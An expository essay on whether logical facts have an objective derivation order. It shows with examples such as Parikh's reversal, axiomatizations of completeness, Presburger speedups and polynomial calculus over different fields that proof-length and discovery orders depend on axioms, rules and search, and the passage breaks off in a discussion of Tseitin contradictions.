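# Is there an objective order among logical facts? How derivation order depends on axioms, proof systems and models of computation

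## What would it mean for one logical fact to come before another?

A logical fact is a truth of logic or mathematics, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 or that a certain program prints 7336 on a certain input. Logical facts don't become true at particular times, but people and machines derive them in some order, and some take longer to derive than others. Some decision theorists, who study what it is rational to choose, would like to use an order of this kind so that one logical fact could depend on another roughly as an effect depends on its cause. Whether they can depends on whether the order belongs to the facts themselves or only to the way someone derives them.

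### Systems, proofs and programs

Derivation in the exact sense takes place inside a formal system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, such a system has axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules of inference, which produce new statements from old ones. There must be a mechanical procedure for checking whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A theorem is the last statement of a proof.

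You can check a proof without understanding what it means. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford illustrate this with a toy system whose only axiom is the string MI. One of its four rules adds a U to any string that ends in I, and another doubles whatever follows the M. Applying these two rules in turn gives the sequence MI, MIU, MIUIU, which is a proof of MIUIU.

Arithmetic works the same way with more interesting strings. In Trinity College Dublin's *A formal system for arithmetic* a stroke means "the next number", so that $0'$ is 1 and $0''$ is 2. Two of the five arithmetical axioms define addition: $x + 0 = x$, and $x + y' = (x + y)'$. Here is a complete proof that the number after 2 + 0 is 3:

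1. $\forall x\,(x + 0 = x)$, an axiom ("for every $x$, $x + 0 = x$").
2. $0'' + 0 = 0''$, from line 1, with $0''$ in place of $x$.
3. $(0'' + 0)' = 0'''$, from line 2, with a stroke added to both sides.

The ten-line proof of 2 + 2 = 4 in Trinity College Dublin's *A formal proof* also begins with these lines. The other seven lines introduce the second addition axiom and use it twice, first to derive 2 + 1 = 3 and then to derive 2 + 2 = 4.

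Adding the principle of induction (if a property holds of 0, and holds of the next number whenever it holds of a number, then it holds of every number) gives Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard formal system for the whole numbers. The Dublin notes state induction as a rule, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it as an infinite family of axioms. Both are versions of PA, which shows that one body of theorems can have many axiomatizations, a point that matters later.

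The output of a program is a logical fact too. A run that halts is a finite list of machine states, each of which follows from the one before by a fixed rule, so it resembles a proof. A system with enough arithmetic can code the list as a number and prove what the last state contains. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) apply this to choices in *Functional Decision Theory*. They argue that if a decision function returns "cooperate" for some input, then as a matter of logic it could not have returned "defect" for the same input, just as 6288 + 1048 could not have equalled anything but 7336.

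### Why anyone wants an order

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment. To compare its options, the procedure must evaluate what would happen if it took each one. But it will select exactly one action, so supposing that it takes any other contradicts a logical fact. A claim about what would be true under such a supposition is a logical counterfactual.

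Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents who cannot communicate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Causal decision theory, which counts only an action's physical effects, treats the other agent's move as independent, with some probability $p$ of cooperation. Cooperation is then worth $2p$ and defection $2p + 1$, so the theory recommends defection. Many decision theorists accept that verdict. Soares and Fallenstein reject it because identical deterministic agents in identical positions do the same thing. To take this into account, an agent needs to know which other facts vary with its own output. Its twin's move does, but the sum of 6288 and 1048 presumably doesn't.

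Yudkowsky and Soares propose to handle this with a diagram modeled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs. The agent directly sets the variable for its own output, recomputes everything that the arrows lead to from there, and leaves the rest unchanged. Pearl explains how to find the arrows between physical causes and effects by observation and experiment, but there is no such account for logical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory.

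Logical implication alone does not put one fact before another. In the sense of "if" that formal systems normally use, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Any two truths therefore imply each other, so 2 + 2 = 4 implies that there are infinitely many primes, and vice versa. A false statement implies everything. If a program in fact outputs "defect", then "if it outputs 'cooperate', the agent gets a million" is true, and so is "if it outputs 'cooperate', the agent gets nothing". The essay *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* adds that an agent which has not yet worked out its own action may still find such conditionals informative, while an observer with more computing power finds them empty. Valid inference can also run from effect to cause, as *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* points out about a proof that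 starts from an agent's action and infers the search that led to it.

So the diagram lacks asymmetry, and an order would supply some. If arrows may run only from earlier facts to later ones, there are no loops and "downstream" has a definite meaning. An order would still leave much open, since one fact could precede another and have no bearing on it, just as most past events have no bearing on most later ones.

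### Logical time

*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Abram Demski, LessWrong, 2018) calls this kind of before and after logical time. Its first example is a chess player who considers moving a bishop, plays the game forward mentally, sees that it ends in a loss several moves later, and leaves the bishop where it is. Nobody plays the losing game on a board, but it still exists as a consequence of the position, and the player's actual move depends on it. The player is therefore logically later than the losing game, even though that game would have come after the move in ordinary time.

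Someone who predicts a choice is trying to be logically later than it, and two agents who predict each other are competing to be later. Demski notes that winning this competition can be a mistake. In the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, a driver in a sense wants to be earlier, so that the other has to adapt.

Demski tells readers not to take the idea of logical time too seriously. He treats it as an aid to intuition and has no interest in formally defining it separately from formal work on logical causality. When a commenter objected that "logical" was an odd word for this sort of time, Demski replied that the name brings out a paradox, since logical truth is timeless and yet "any logical system must have a proof ordering".

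Within a proof, each line must follow the lines it uses, but much of the remaining order can vary. The Dublin proof of 2 + 2 = 4 starts with $x + 0 = x$ and introduces the other addition axiom at line 4. A seven-line proof in Docs.rs' *One Plus One Equals Two*, a page of software documentation, starts with that other axiom and introduces $x + 0 = x$ later. Either proof would be just as good with the two axioms in the opposite order. A theorem also has many proofs, and a formal system determines which lists of statements are proofs but not the order in which to go through them. Assigning theorems a time therefore requires adding a way to rank them.

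### Three candidate orders

*Shortest proof.* One theorem comes before another if its shortest proof is shorter. Demski uses a version of this as a toy model, in which a theorem prover goes through every theorem, for instance in order of proof length, and a theorem's logical time is when it is proved. He also finds a puzzle in this model about predictors whose stronger logic gives them shorter proofs. Smith (2011), in *Gödel Without (Too Many) Tears*, points out that an axiom written down by itself counts as a one-line proof, so a system's axioms come first, whatever they are.

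*Time of discovery.* One theorem comes before another if a given search reaches it sooner. Because a machine can check proofs, it can generate every finite list of statements in turn, keep the lists that are proofs, and eventually reach every theorem. If it goes through the lists by length, it reproduces the order by shortest proof, but it can also go through them in other orders.

*Computing cost.* A fact about the output of a computation comes earlier if the computation takes fewer steps.

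The proofs above of 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 have seven and ten lines respectively. They use only three moves: substituting a numeral for a variable, adding a stroke to both sides of an equation, and chaining two equations together. They are the shortest proofs possible with those moves alone, though using the rest of the system might conceivably allow shorter ones. To compare order of discovery, suppose a search starts from the two addition axioms and in each round applies all three moves to everything it already has, substituting only the numerals 0, 1 and 2. To compare computation steps, suppose a program adds by the same two axioms, removing strokes from the second number one at a time until it reaches 0, where each use of an axiom counts as one step.

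| Measure | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of proof | 7 | 10 |
| Round in which the search finds it | 3 | 5 |
| Steps of the adding program | 2 | 3 |

All three measures put 1 + 1 = 2 first, but their agreement is less significant than it looks because each in effect counts the strokes on the second number. The order given by "shortest proof" also depends on whether length is measured in lines or symbols. For 1,000,000 + 1 = 1,000,001, the proof has seven lines and the program takes two steps, the same as for 1 + 1 = 2, so by both measures this sum comes before 2 + 2 = 4. If proof length is measured in symbols, it comes long after 2 + 2 = 4, because this notation writes a million as a 0 with a million strokes.

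The measures also cover different facts. The amount of computation applies directly to what a program outputs, but no program can verify that any two numbers have a sum by trying every pair, so that fact needs a proof. Proof length covers such general statements if they are theorems. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the statement that PA is consistent, Con(PA), is not a theorem of PA if PA is consistent. Con(PA) therefore has no place in PA's order, but it is among the first facts in a system that takes it as an axiom.

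### When an order belongs to the facts

In a total order, one of any two different items comes before the other. Ordering facts by proof length gives a total order if some convention, such as alphabetical order, breaks the ties. A partial order also excludes loops but may leave some pairs unordered, such as the two addition axioms in the proofs above, or two spacelike separated events in relativity, which cannot affect each other. An order of either kind is canonical if the facts themselves fix it, so that it stays the same when only the formalism (the axioms, rules, notation or machine) changes.

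Canonicity matters because more than one agent is meant to use logical time. In the comments on Demski's essay, dranorter asked when agents would have any incentive to use compatible notions of it. A canonical order would give them at least one notion they could all converge on. Without one, two agents may disagree about which of their choices depends on which, even if neither has made a mistake.

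That suggests testing an order by changing the formalism, keeping the facts the same, and seeing whether the order survives. A single reversal shows that the order was not canonical, but surviving one change proves little because a later change could still disrupt it. Someone defending the order after a reversal could reply that one of the two formalisms is the right one, but they would need a reason other than habit or convenience.

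Trinity College Dublin's *Formal proofs* gives two proofs of 2 + 2 = 4, one of ten lines in the usual logic and one of 23 lines in a logic that does not assume that every expression refers to something. The first nine lines of the longer proof only establish that 0, 1 and 2 exist. In the same logic, proving that any two numbers have a sum takes 40 lines and an induction. In the usual logic, according to the notes, four lines would do, since having a notation for $x + y$ almost presupposes that there is such a number. By proof length, then, the general statement comes before 2 + 2 = 4 in the usual logic and after it in the other.

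The trial is imperfect because nobody has shown that the longer proofs are the shortest available, and the second logic adds axioms about existence as well as changing the rules. Trinity College Dublin also warns that in the usual logic, a notation for subtraction would give an equally quick proof that any two natural numbers have a natural number as their difference, which is false of 2 − 3. Someone could therefore argue that the 40-line proof shows how much work it really takes to prove that sums exist. That argument would have to rest on the merits of the two logics, because the facts about 2 + 2 and about sums are the same in both.

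## Can a different choice of axioms or search procedure reverse the order?

In 1973 the logician Rohit Parikh remarked that adding a theorem to a system as an axiom shortens that theorem's proof. This is enough to reverse the order of almost any two theorems when they are ranked by proof length.

Suppose A and B are theorems of some system, neither is an axiom, and A has the shorter proof, counted in lines. If we add B to the axioms, its proof takes one line. A is still not an axiom, so its proof needs at least two lines, one for A and one for something it follows from. B therefore now comes before A. The theorems are the same as before, because the old proof of B can replace the new axiom wherever a proof uses it.

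In PA, the proofs of 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 had seven and ten lines. Adding 2 + 2 = 4 as an axiom reverses this order without changing anything about the numbers, since its proof then takes one line, while the proof of 1 + 1 = 2 takes between two and seven. Any other non-axiom can be put ahead of all the rest in the same way. If A is already an axiom, adding B as an axiom only produces a tie, but replacing A with "A and 0 = 0" then puts B ahead, because deriving A takes a further line or two. (This leaves aside axioms of pure logic, such as $x = x$, which belong with the rules of proof.) Proposals that derive counterfactuals from proof lengths have the same problem, since adding a lemma can change their results.

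Logicians who study proof length know about this dependence. In *The Lengths of Proofs*, Pudlak (1998) prefers the word "axiomatization" to "theory" because different axioms for the same theorems may give different shortest proofs.

Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* describes an extreme case based on a method of the logician William Craig. The construction gives each proof in PA a code number, then replaces PA's axioms with all statements of the form "A and $k = k$", where $k$ is the code number of a proof of A. A machine can still recognise the axioms, since it can decode $k$ and check whether the result is a proof of A. But every theorem now has a proof of the same small number of lines: the axiom, the logical truth that "A and $k = k$" implies A, and then A. Nearly all theorems therefore tie when ordered by number of lines, so the change of axioms removes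 this order rather than reversing it.

Buss calls this axiomatization "rather pathological", and Parikh excluded it by considering only schematic systems, which have finitely many rules and axiom schemes. A scheme is a template, such as the principle of induction, that yields an axiom whenever its blanks are filled with formulas. Craig's axioms don't come from finitely many such templates. But a single theorem is a template with no blanks, so Parikh's restriction still allows adding one as an axiom, which can still reverse the order of a pair.

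### Counting symbols instead of lines

The argument is weaker if length means the number of symbols. A proof of B ends with B, so it can't be shorter than B, whatever the axioms are. Even if 1,000,000 + 1 = 1,000,001 is an axiom, its proof contains about two million strokes, which makes it much longer than the seven short lines that prove 1 + 1 = 2.

To put the long sum before 1 + 1 = 2, we have to lengthen the proof of 1 + 1 = 2. We can do this by attaching "and $t = t$" to every arithmetical axiom of PA, where $t$ is a 0 with three million strokes, and adding the long sum as an axiom without padding. The theorems stay the same, since a couple of lines strip off the padding. Because 1 + 1 = 2 is not a truth of pure logic, any proof of it must use an arithmetical axiom. If the proof uses a padded axiom, it contains over six million symbols. If it uses only the long sum, it contains that sum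 and at least one further line. Either way it is longer than the one-line proof of the long sum, which therefore comes first.

So the order by symbols is no more canonical than the order by lines. It is harder to change, though, and this particular reversal requires axioms that nobody would want to work with.

### Changing the search

The order of discovery is even easier to change, because the axioms can stay the same. The search described earlier found 1 + 1 = 2 in round 3 and 2 + 2 = 4 in round 5. Suppose it substitutes only the numeral 2 for $x$ in the addition axioms during the first five rounds and allows 1 from the sixth round on, while its substitutions for $y$ stay the same. It still finds 2 + 2 = 4 in round 5, but it doesn't find 1 + 1 = 2 until round 8.

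A search can find the theorems in any order in which a program can print them. Given a program that prints every theorem and nothing else, the search takes the first theorem printed and goes through all finite lists of statements, in order of length, until it reaches a proof of that theorem. It outputs the theorem with its proof, then does the same for the second theorem, and so on. Each stage ends because every theorem has a proof. Swapping two theorems in the program's output reverses the order in which the search finds them.

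The search can reasonably ignore any other proofs it passes on the way. A mathematician trying to prove one conjecture also ignores most of what follows from the axioms, and the axioms don't determine which conjecture to try first. Counting all the work the search does along the way would measure the amount of computation instead of the order of discovery.

Some orders are impossible. No search can list the theorems of PA in order of statement length, shortest first. If one could, you could test whether any statement is a theorem by running the search until it listed either that statement or a longer one. No program can do this for every statement of arithmetic, so no such search exists. But this limit applies only to the infinite list as a whole. A search can list any finite set of theorems in any order, so the limit does not fix the order of any pair.

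### Completeness and the intermediate value theorem

Nobody would seriously adopt 2 + 2 = 4 as an axiom. A defender of a canonical order could dismiss such cases as contrived and compare only sets of axioms that mathematicians have good reasons to use. The order would then have to stay the same from one natural set of axioms to another.

The real numbers provide a test. They form an ordered field, a collection of numbers whose addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and "less than" obey the usual laws of school algebra. The rational numbers (the fractions) also form an ordered field, so these laws don't distinguish the two, and calculus needs something more. Most textbooks add Dedekind completeness, the axiom that every non-empty set of numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. The rationals fail this because the set of rationals whose square is below 2 has rational upper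 bounds but no least one.

The intermediate value theorem is one of the first results that calculus students derive from completeness. If a continuous function $f$ is negative at $a$ and positive at $b$, where $a < b$, then it is zero somewhere between them. The theorem fails in the rationals, since $x^2 - 2$ is negative at 1 and positive at 2 but is not zero at any rational number.

*Real Analysis in Reverse* (Propp, 2012) argues that many theorems of calculus are equivalent to completeness and could replace it as an axiom. Since any two truths imply each other in the ordinary sense, Propp treats each theorem as a statement that may be true in some ordered fields and false in others. One theorem then implies another if every ordered field that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

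The intermediate value theorem is equivalent to completeness in this sense. Suppose first that completeness holds, and let $c$ be the least upper bound of the points between $a$ and $b$ at which $f$ is negative. If $f(c)$ were negative, then by continuity $f$ would still be negative slightly beyond $c$, so $c$ would not be an upper bound. If $f(c)$ were positive, $f$ would already be positive slightly before $c$, so a smaller number would also be an upper bound. Hence $f(c) = 0$.

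For the other direction, suppose that the intermediate value theorem holds but some non-empty set $S$ has upper bounds and no least one. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is an upper bound of $S$, and −1 if it is not. Near any upper bound, $f$ is constantly 1, because there is always a smaller upper bound. Near any other number, $f$ is constantly −1, because some member of $S$ is larger than that number. So $f$ is continuous and takes the values −1 and 1 but is never zero, which contradicts the intermediate value theorem.

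A book can take either completeness or the intermediate value theorem as an axiom, and it then has to prove the other. If the two are ordered by the number of lines in their proofs, the one taken as an axiom comes first.

Propp thinks the usual completeness axiom is in a sense more efficient for getting calculus started, but he favours the cut property for its symmetry and simplicity. It states that if you divide all the real numbers into a left part and a right part, with every number in the left part less than every number in the right, there is a number at which the division falls. Dedekind singled this property out, and Propp suggests that it would be standard if history had gone slightly differently. There are many other candidates. *Five Circles* (2026), a paper on theorems equivalent to completeness, cites a 2014 article by Deveau and Teismann whose title begins with "72+42", referring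 to 72 characterizations of completeness and 42 of a related property.

Not every theorem can replace completeness as an axiom, however. Propp discusses three convergence tests for infinite series: the alternating series test, the absolute convergence theorem and the ratio test. Only one of them is equivalent to completeness. The other two also hold in some ordered fields that are not complete, so neither could take its place. The argument from natural axioms therefore applies to fewer pairs of theorems than the argument from arbitrary axioms, which applies to nearly all of them. But it does apply to completeness and the intermediate value theorem. If proof length tracked which facts are more basic, one would expect it to give a definite answer for this pair.

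### How much longer can the proofs become?

The examples so far add one statement to the axioms or remove it. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (Pakhomov and Daoud, 2026) shows that choosing between two natural axiomatizations can also have enormous effects on theorems that are axioms in neither.

Presburger arithmetic is the theory of the whole numbers from 0 up with addition but no multiplication. Pakhomov and Daoud compare two axiomatizations that share a few basic axioms: addition obeys the usual laws, no number plus 1 is 0, every number except 0 is some number plus 1, and of any two numbers one is at least as large as the other. The first axiomatization, PrA, adds the principle of induction for every formula in the language. The second, PrA_alt, instead adds, for each prime number $p$, the axiom that every number leaves a remainder from 0 to $p - 1$ when divided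 by $p$. The theorems of both are exactly the truths about addition that the language can express.

Pakhomov and Daoud prove that PrA has at least a double exponential speedup over PrA_alt. For some sequence of theorems, the $n$-th theorem has a PrA proof of length polynomial in $n$, while every PrA_alt proof of it has at least $2^{2^{n^{\varepsilon}}}$ characters, for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$.

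The $n$-th theorem states that division with remainder works for every divisor from 1 up to $2^{2^n}$. It would be gigantic if written out case by case, but it can be stated compactly. Every number up to $2^{2^n}$ has the form $y_1 y_2 + y_3$, where none of the three parts exceeds $2^{2^{n-1}}$. A formula that defines multiplication by the smaller numbers can therefore be used to define multiplication by the larger ones, and a technique due to the logician Robert Solovay keeps the formula from multiplying in size at every stage.

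PrA proves the theorem by the usual induction on $x$. Zero divided by $y$ leaves remainder 0. If $x$ leaves remainder $r$, then $x + 1$ leaves remainder $r + 1$, unless $r$ was $y - 1$, in which case the remainder returns to 0 and the quotient rises by 1. The same template works for every $n$.

PrA_alt has no induction, so the proof has to use the axioms about primes. To show that small primes are not enough, Pakhomov and Daoud construct, for each prime $p$, a number system that contains the ordinary numbers and infinitely large ones built from a new element $X$. It includes every fraction of $X$ whose denominator has only prime factors below $p$, but not $X/p$. The basic axioms and the remainder axioms for primes below $p$ all hold in this system, but $X$ cannot be divided by $p$ even with a remainder. Therefore, for every prime $p$ below $2^{2^n}$, a proof of the $n$-th division theorem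 must use the axiom for some prime at least as large as $p$. Since there is always a prime between a number and its double, the proof must use the axiom for some prime above $2^{2^n - 1}$. That axiom lists every possible remainder, so it is more than $2^{2^n - 1}$ characters long. For $n = 5$, the proof already has more than two billion characters.

Their second example returns to the real numbers, in a language for statements about numbers but not about sets or functions in general. The first axiomatization, RCF, adds to the ordered-field axioms that every positive number has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a zero. The second, which they name after Alfred Tarski, replaces the axioms about roots with a scheme stating that every non-empty bounded set definable by a formula has a least upper bound. This is close to the choice between the intermediate value theorem and completeness.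 A polynomial of odd degree is negative far out in one direction and positive far out in the other, so the intermediate value theorem gives it a zero. According to nLab's *real closed field*, that theorem, restricted to polynomials, is one of several equivalent ways to characterize the number systems that satisfy RCF.

Here too the speedup is at least double exponential, and Tarski's axioms give the shorter proofs. The test theorems state that 2 has a $y$-th root for every whole number $y$ from 2 to $2^{2^n}$. With least upper bounds, a single argument covers all of them, since the root is the least upper bound of the numbers whose $y$-th power is at most 2. A proof from RCF needs an axiom about polynomials of enormous degree, because if you start from the rationals and keep adding square roots and roots of polynomials of odd degree below a prime $p$, you never obtain a $p$-th root of 2.

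Pakhomov and Daoud compare lengths, not orders, but their bounds imply that the order can reverse. For a large $n$, there is a wide gap between the length of the PrA proof of the $n$-th division theorem and $2^{2^n - 1}$ characters, so some prime has a remainder axiom whose length falls between them. In PrA the division theorem comes first, because a proof of the remainder statement cannot be shorter than the statement. In PrA_alt the remainder statement comes first, because it is an axiom and the division theorem needs a longer axiom. The order reverses even when length is measured in symbols, and no padding is needed.

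There are reasons to choose either system. PrA gives shorter proofs and follows the familiar description of the whole numbers, while PrA_alt isolates the principles needed to decide every question in the language. The speedup from PrA is also bounded. Pakhomov and Daoud prove that every truth $F$ of Presburger arithmetic has a proof in PrA_alt of at most $2^{2^{2^{P(|F|)}}}$ characters, where $|F|$ is the length of $F$ and $P$ is some polynomial. This bound is huge, but you can compute it in advance from $|F|$.

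### Stronger theories

Stronger theories can shorten proofs without even that kind of limit. The logician Kurt Gödel announced this result, now called his speedup theorem, in a short paper of 1936. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, states it for a sequence of increasingly strong systems. $Z_0$ is PA, $Z_1$ is second-order arithmetic, which can also make statements about sets of numbers, $Z_2$ adds sets of such sets, and so on. The theorem says that for theorems of $Z_i$, no computable function of the number of lines needed in $Z_{i+1}$ gives an upper bound on the number needed in $Z_i$.

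For any computable function $f$, such as a tower of $k$ exponents, some theorem of PA has a proof of $k$ lines in second-order arithmetic, for some $k$, but no proof in PA of $f(k)$ lines or fewer. A faster-growing function just requires a different theorem.

Gödel never published a proof, but there is a simple one if length is measured in symbols, which Pudlak credits to Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski (1971). It works even when the stronger system is just PA with the extra axiom Con(PA). Suppose some computable function $f$ converted proof lengths in the stronger system into upper bounds on the shortest proofs in PA. Take any statement $\varphi$ and consider "Con(PA) or $\varphi$". This has a proof in the stronger system that is not much longer than the statement itself, since it follows immediately from the axiom Con(PA). If it is also a theorem of PA, then $f$ gives a limit on the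 length of its shortest proof there. Only finitely many proofs are that short, so a machine could check them all and find out whether "Con(PA) or $\varphi$" is a theorem of PA. That is the same as finding out whether $\varphi$ follows from PA together with the denial of Con(PA), and no machine can do this for every $\varphi$, so no such $f$ exists.

This argument fails if we measure proofs by their number of lines. A line can be arbitrarily long, so infinitely many proofs have at most $k$ lines, and a machine can't check them all. Parikh found a way around this in 1973, as Buss explains in his survey. For each number $n$, there is a statement that no proof in PA of size $n$ or less ends in 0 = 1. Second-order arithmetic can prove each of these statements within the same fixed number of lines, by proving Con(PA) and then substituting $n$. PA also proves each statement, but the number of lines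 it needs grows without bound. This is because Parikh showed that if PA can prove that each number $n$ has a property, always within the same number of lines, then it can also prove that every number has the property. Here that general statement is Con(PA), which PA cannot prove if it is consistent.

Parikh's proof requires a version of PA that expresses addition and multiplication as relations among three numbers, without terms of the form $x + y$. Kreisel's conjecture is that his principle also holds for PA in its usual notation, and *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture* (Cavagnetto) describes it as an open problem. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) avoids this difficulty and gives the first publicly known proof of Gödel's claim for lines in the usual notation. Buss used statements that assert that they themselves need long proofs, rather than statements about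 consistency, and also gave a second proof without self-reference. He showed that for every $i$ there is an infinite family of theorems of $Z_i$ that all have proofs of at most $k$ lines in $Z_{i+1}$, for one fixed $k$, while no fixed number of lines is enough for all of them in $Z_i$.

Two systems can differ greatly in proof length even when they prove the same theorems in a shared language, so a defender of a canonical order cannot explain every disagreement about length by saying that the systems have different theorems, as $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ do. Pudlak's example compares two systems of set theory. ZF, which for him includes the axiom of choice, deals only with sets. GB, named after Gödel and Paul Bernays, also deals with classes, which are collections that may be too big to be sets. The two systems prove exactly the same statements about sets. But for certain statements about the consistency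 of ZF, one for each $n$, the lengths of the proofs in GB grow only as a polynomial in $n$, while in ZF they grow at least as fast as a fixed power of a tower of $n$ twos. A tower of four twos is 65,536, and a tower of five is a number with almost 20,000 digits.

### From speedup to reversal

A stronger system can shorten every proof without changing the order of the theorems. The order would stay the same if every proof became half as long, or if every length shrank to its logarithm. Two theorems switch places only if the speedup is uneven enough that the one with the longer proof ends up with the shorter one.

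When proof length is counted in symbols, the speedup is always uneven, because the proofs of some theorems cannot get much shorter. Consider the equation $t = t$, where $t$ is a 0 with $s$ strokes. Stating it takes more than $2s$ symbols in any system, and in any system with the usual logic of equality it has a proof only a few times longer than the statement. Now suppose that some theorem has a proof of $s$ symbols in the stronger system but needs more than a hundred times as many in the weaker one. This theorem comes before $t = t$ in the stronger system and after it in the weaker one. So a speedup by a large enough constant factor reverses the order of some pair, and the speedups from ZF to GB and from PA to PA with Con(PA) are far larger than that.

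When proof length is counted in lines, Buss's family of theorems gives a reversal. The equation does not, because it can be proved in a few lines however many strokes it has. Each member of Buss's family has a proof of at most $k$ lines in the stronger system, but there is no bound on the number of lines the members need in the weaker one. Let C be another theorem of the weaker system that needs $c$ lines there and more than $k$ lines in the stronger system. Infinitely many members of the family need more than $c$ lines in the weaker system, so C comes before them in that system and after them in the stronger one.

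The argument requires such a theorem C to exist. There might not be one in Craig's axiomatization, because every theorem there has a proof within the same small number of lines. In the usual schematic systems, one example is a true equation preceded by a very large, even number of negation signs, because a few applications of finitely many templates cannot handle a row of arbitrary length. Pudlak mentions a similar fact about ordinary propositional logic, where proving "$p$ or not $p$" with $2^n$ negation signs in front takes a number of lines at least proportional to $2^n$.

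As theories become stronger, the order of any two theorems by length of shortest proof eventually stops changing, provided each system includes all the axioms and rules of the one before. A theorem's shortest proof can then only get shorter or stay the same length, and because lengths are whole numbers, each can fall only finitely many times. But the final order depends on which axioms people add. If they add 2 + 2 = 4 first and never add 1 + 1 = 2, then 2 + 2 = 4 will always have the shorter proof, counted in lines. A different series of additions gives the opposite order, even though every axiom in both series is true.

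There is also no obvious point at which to stop adding axioms. Pudlak points out that if a system contains enough arithmetic, any consistent extension that proves something new gives arbitrarily large computable speedups. He finds this "rather disturbing" for his own field, where researchers would like to show that hard open questions have no proofs of manageable length. Suppose someone showed that ZF has no such proof settling whether P equals NP, that is, whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. There might still be a short proof in ZF plus the statement that ZF is consistent, which most people who use ZF already believe.

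## Can the order change when only the rules of proof differ?

Propositional logic is a good place to test the effect of rules alone. Its formulas are built from variables with connectives such as "and", "or" and "not", and its truths are the tautologies, the formulas that are true whichever variables are true or false. If two systems both prove every tautology and nothing else, any difference in how they rank the tautologies cannot be due to one system proving more theorems than the other.

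Many of these systems prove a tautology by deriving a contradiction from its negation. The polynomial calculus does this using algebra.

### Refuting statements with polynomials

Each line of a polynomial calculus proof is a polynomial, which stands for the claim that it equals 0. The coefficients come from a fixed field, a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Small fields are enough, such as $F_2$, which has only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, and $F_3$, which has 0, 1 and 2, with 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. A field's characteristic is the smallest number of ones that add up to 0, so $F_2$ has characteristic 2 and $F_3$ has characteristic 3.

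The two rules let you add multiples of two earlier lines and multiply an earlier line by a variable. The starting lines are the claims you want to refute, along with $x^2 - x$ for each variable $x$, which forces $x$ to be 0 (false) or 1 (true). A refutation ends with the polynomial 1, which stands for the false equation 1 = 0. The usual measure of difficulty is degree, which is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term, counting repeats, in the refutation that keeps this number smallest.

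Take the claim that three people can be divided into pairs. Let $x$ be 1 if the first and second person form a pair, $y$ if the first and third do, and $z$ if the second and third do. Everyone must be in exactly one pair, so

$$x + y = 1, \quad x + z = 1, \quad y + z = 1.$$

Adding the three equations gives $2x + 2y + 2z = 3$. Over $F_2$ the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, which completes a refutation of degree 1.

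Over $F_3$ the same sum is not a contradiction, because 3 = 0 there. No refutation of degree 1 exists, since $x = y = z = 2$ satisfies all three equations (2 + 2 = 1 in this field). We have to use the fact that the variables are 0 or 1, which takes degree 2. The sum gives $x + y + z = 0$, and subtracting $x + y = 1$ leaves $z = -1$, which is 2. Multiplying by $z$ gives $z^2 = 2z$. But $z^2 = z$, so $z = 0$. Hence 2 = 0, and doubling both sides gives 1 = 0.

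### Pairs against threes

The difference between degree 1 and degree 2 is small, but it grows with the number of people. Suppose we want to divide $n$ people into groups of $p$, where $p$ is prime and $n$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $p$. Each possible group has a variable. For each person, the variables of the groups containing that person must add up to 1, and for every two overlapping groups, the product of their variables must be 0. The product equations give the claim the same meaning over every field. Without them, a person could be in four groups at once over $F_3$, because 4 = 1 there.

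If the field has characteristic $p$, the refutation is easy, with degree 1 however large $n$ is. It consists of adding the $n$ equations for the individual things. Each group contains $p$ things, so its variable appears $p$ times in the sum and vanishes. This leaves 0 = $n$, which is a contradiction because $n$ is 1 in this field.

*Linear Gaps Between Degrees for the Polynomial Calculus Modulo Distinct Primes* (Buss, Grigoriev and colleagues, 2001) proves that in any other characteristic the degree must exceed $\delta n$, for some constant $\delta > 0$. Now let $n$ be a number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 6, such as 7, 13 or 19. Then $n$ things can be divided neither into pairs nor into threes, and the two facts compare as follows.

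| Fact | Degree over $F_2$ | Degree over $F_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ things cannot be divided into pairs | 1 | grows in proportion to $n$ or faster |
| $n$ things cannot be divided into threes | grows in proportion to $n$ or faster | 1 |

For large $n$, the fact about pairs comes first over $F_2$ and the fact about threes comes first over $F_3$. The variables, the starting equations and the two rules are written the same way in both cases, and only the arithmetic of the coefficients differs.

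The reversal in the table requires variables that are 0 or 1. Part of the proof in Buss and colleagues uses 1 and −1 instead. These are the same number in a field of characteristic 2, so the mod-2 contradiction written that way has a solution there and can't be refuted.

### From degree to length

The paper's other family of contradictions, named after the logician Grigori Tseitin, answers the possible objection that degree is the wrong thing to count because it is not proof length. Suppose an odd number of people are at a party, each acquainted with the same even number of the others, and people shake hands only with acquaintances. Then they can't all shake an odd number of hands. Each handshake adds two to the sum of their counts, so the sum is even, but an odd number of odd counts has an odd sum.

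Over $F_2$ this argument is itself a short refutation. For each person, the variables for that person's possible handshakes must add up to 1. In the sum of these conditions every variable appears twice and cancels, which leaves 0 = 1.

Over $F_3$, multiplication can keep track of odd and even, although addition doesn't. We replace each variable $x$ by $y = 1 - 2x$, which is −1 for a handshake and 1 for none. The condition "an odd number of handshakes" then means that a product of variables equals −1. We combine the conditions on two people by multiplying them, and if the two are acquainted, their shared variable drops out because $y^2 = 1$. Repeating this for any group of people gives an equation for the product of all variables that link someone inside the group to someone outside.

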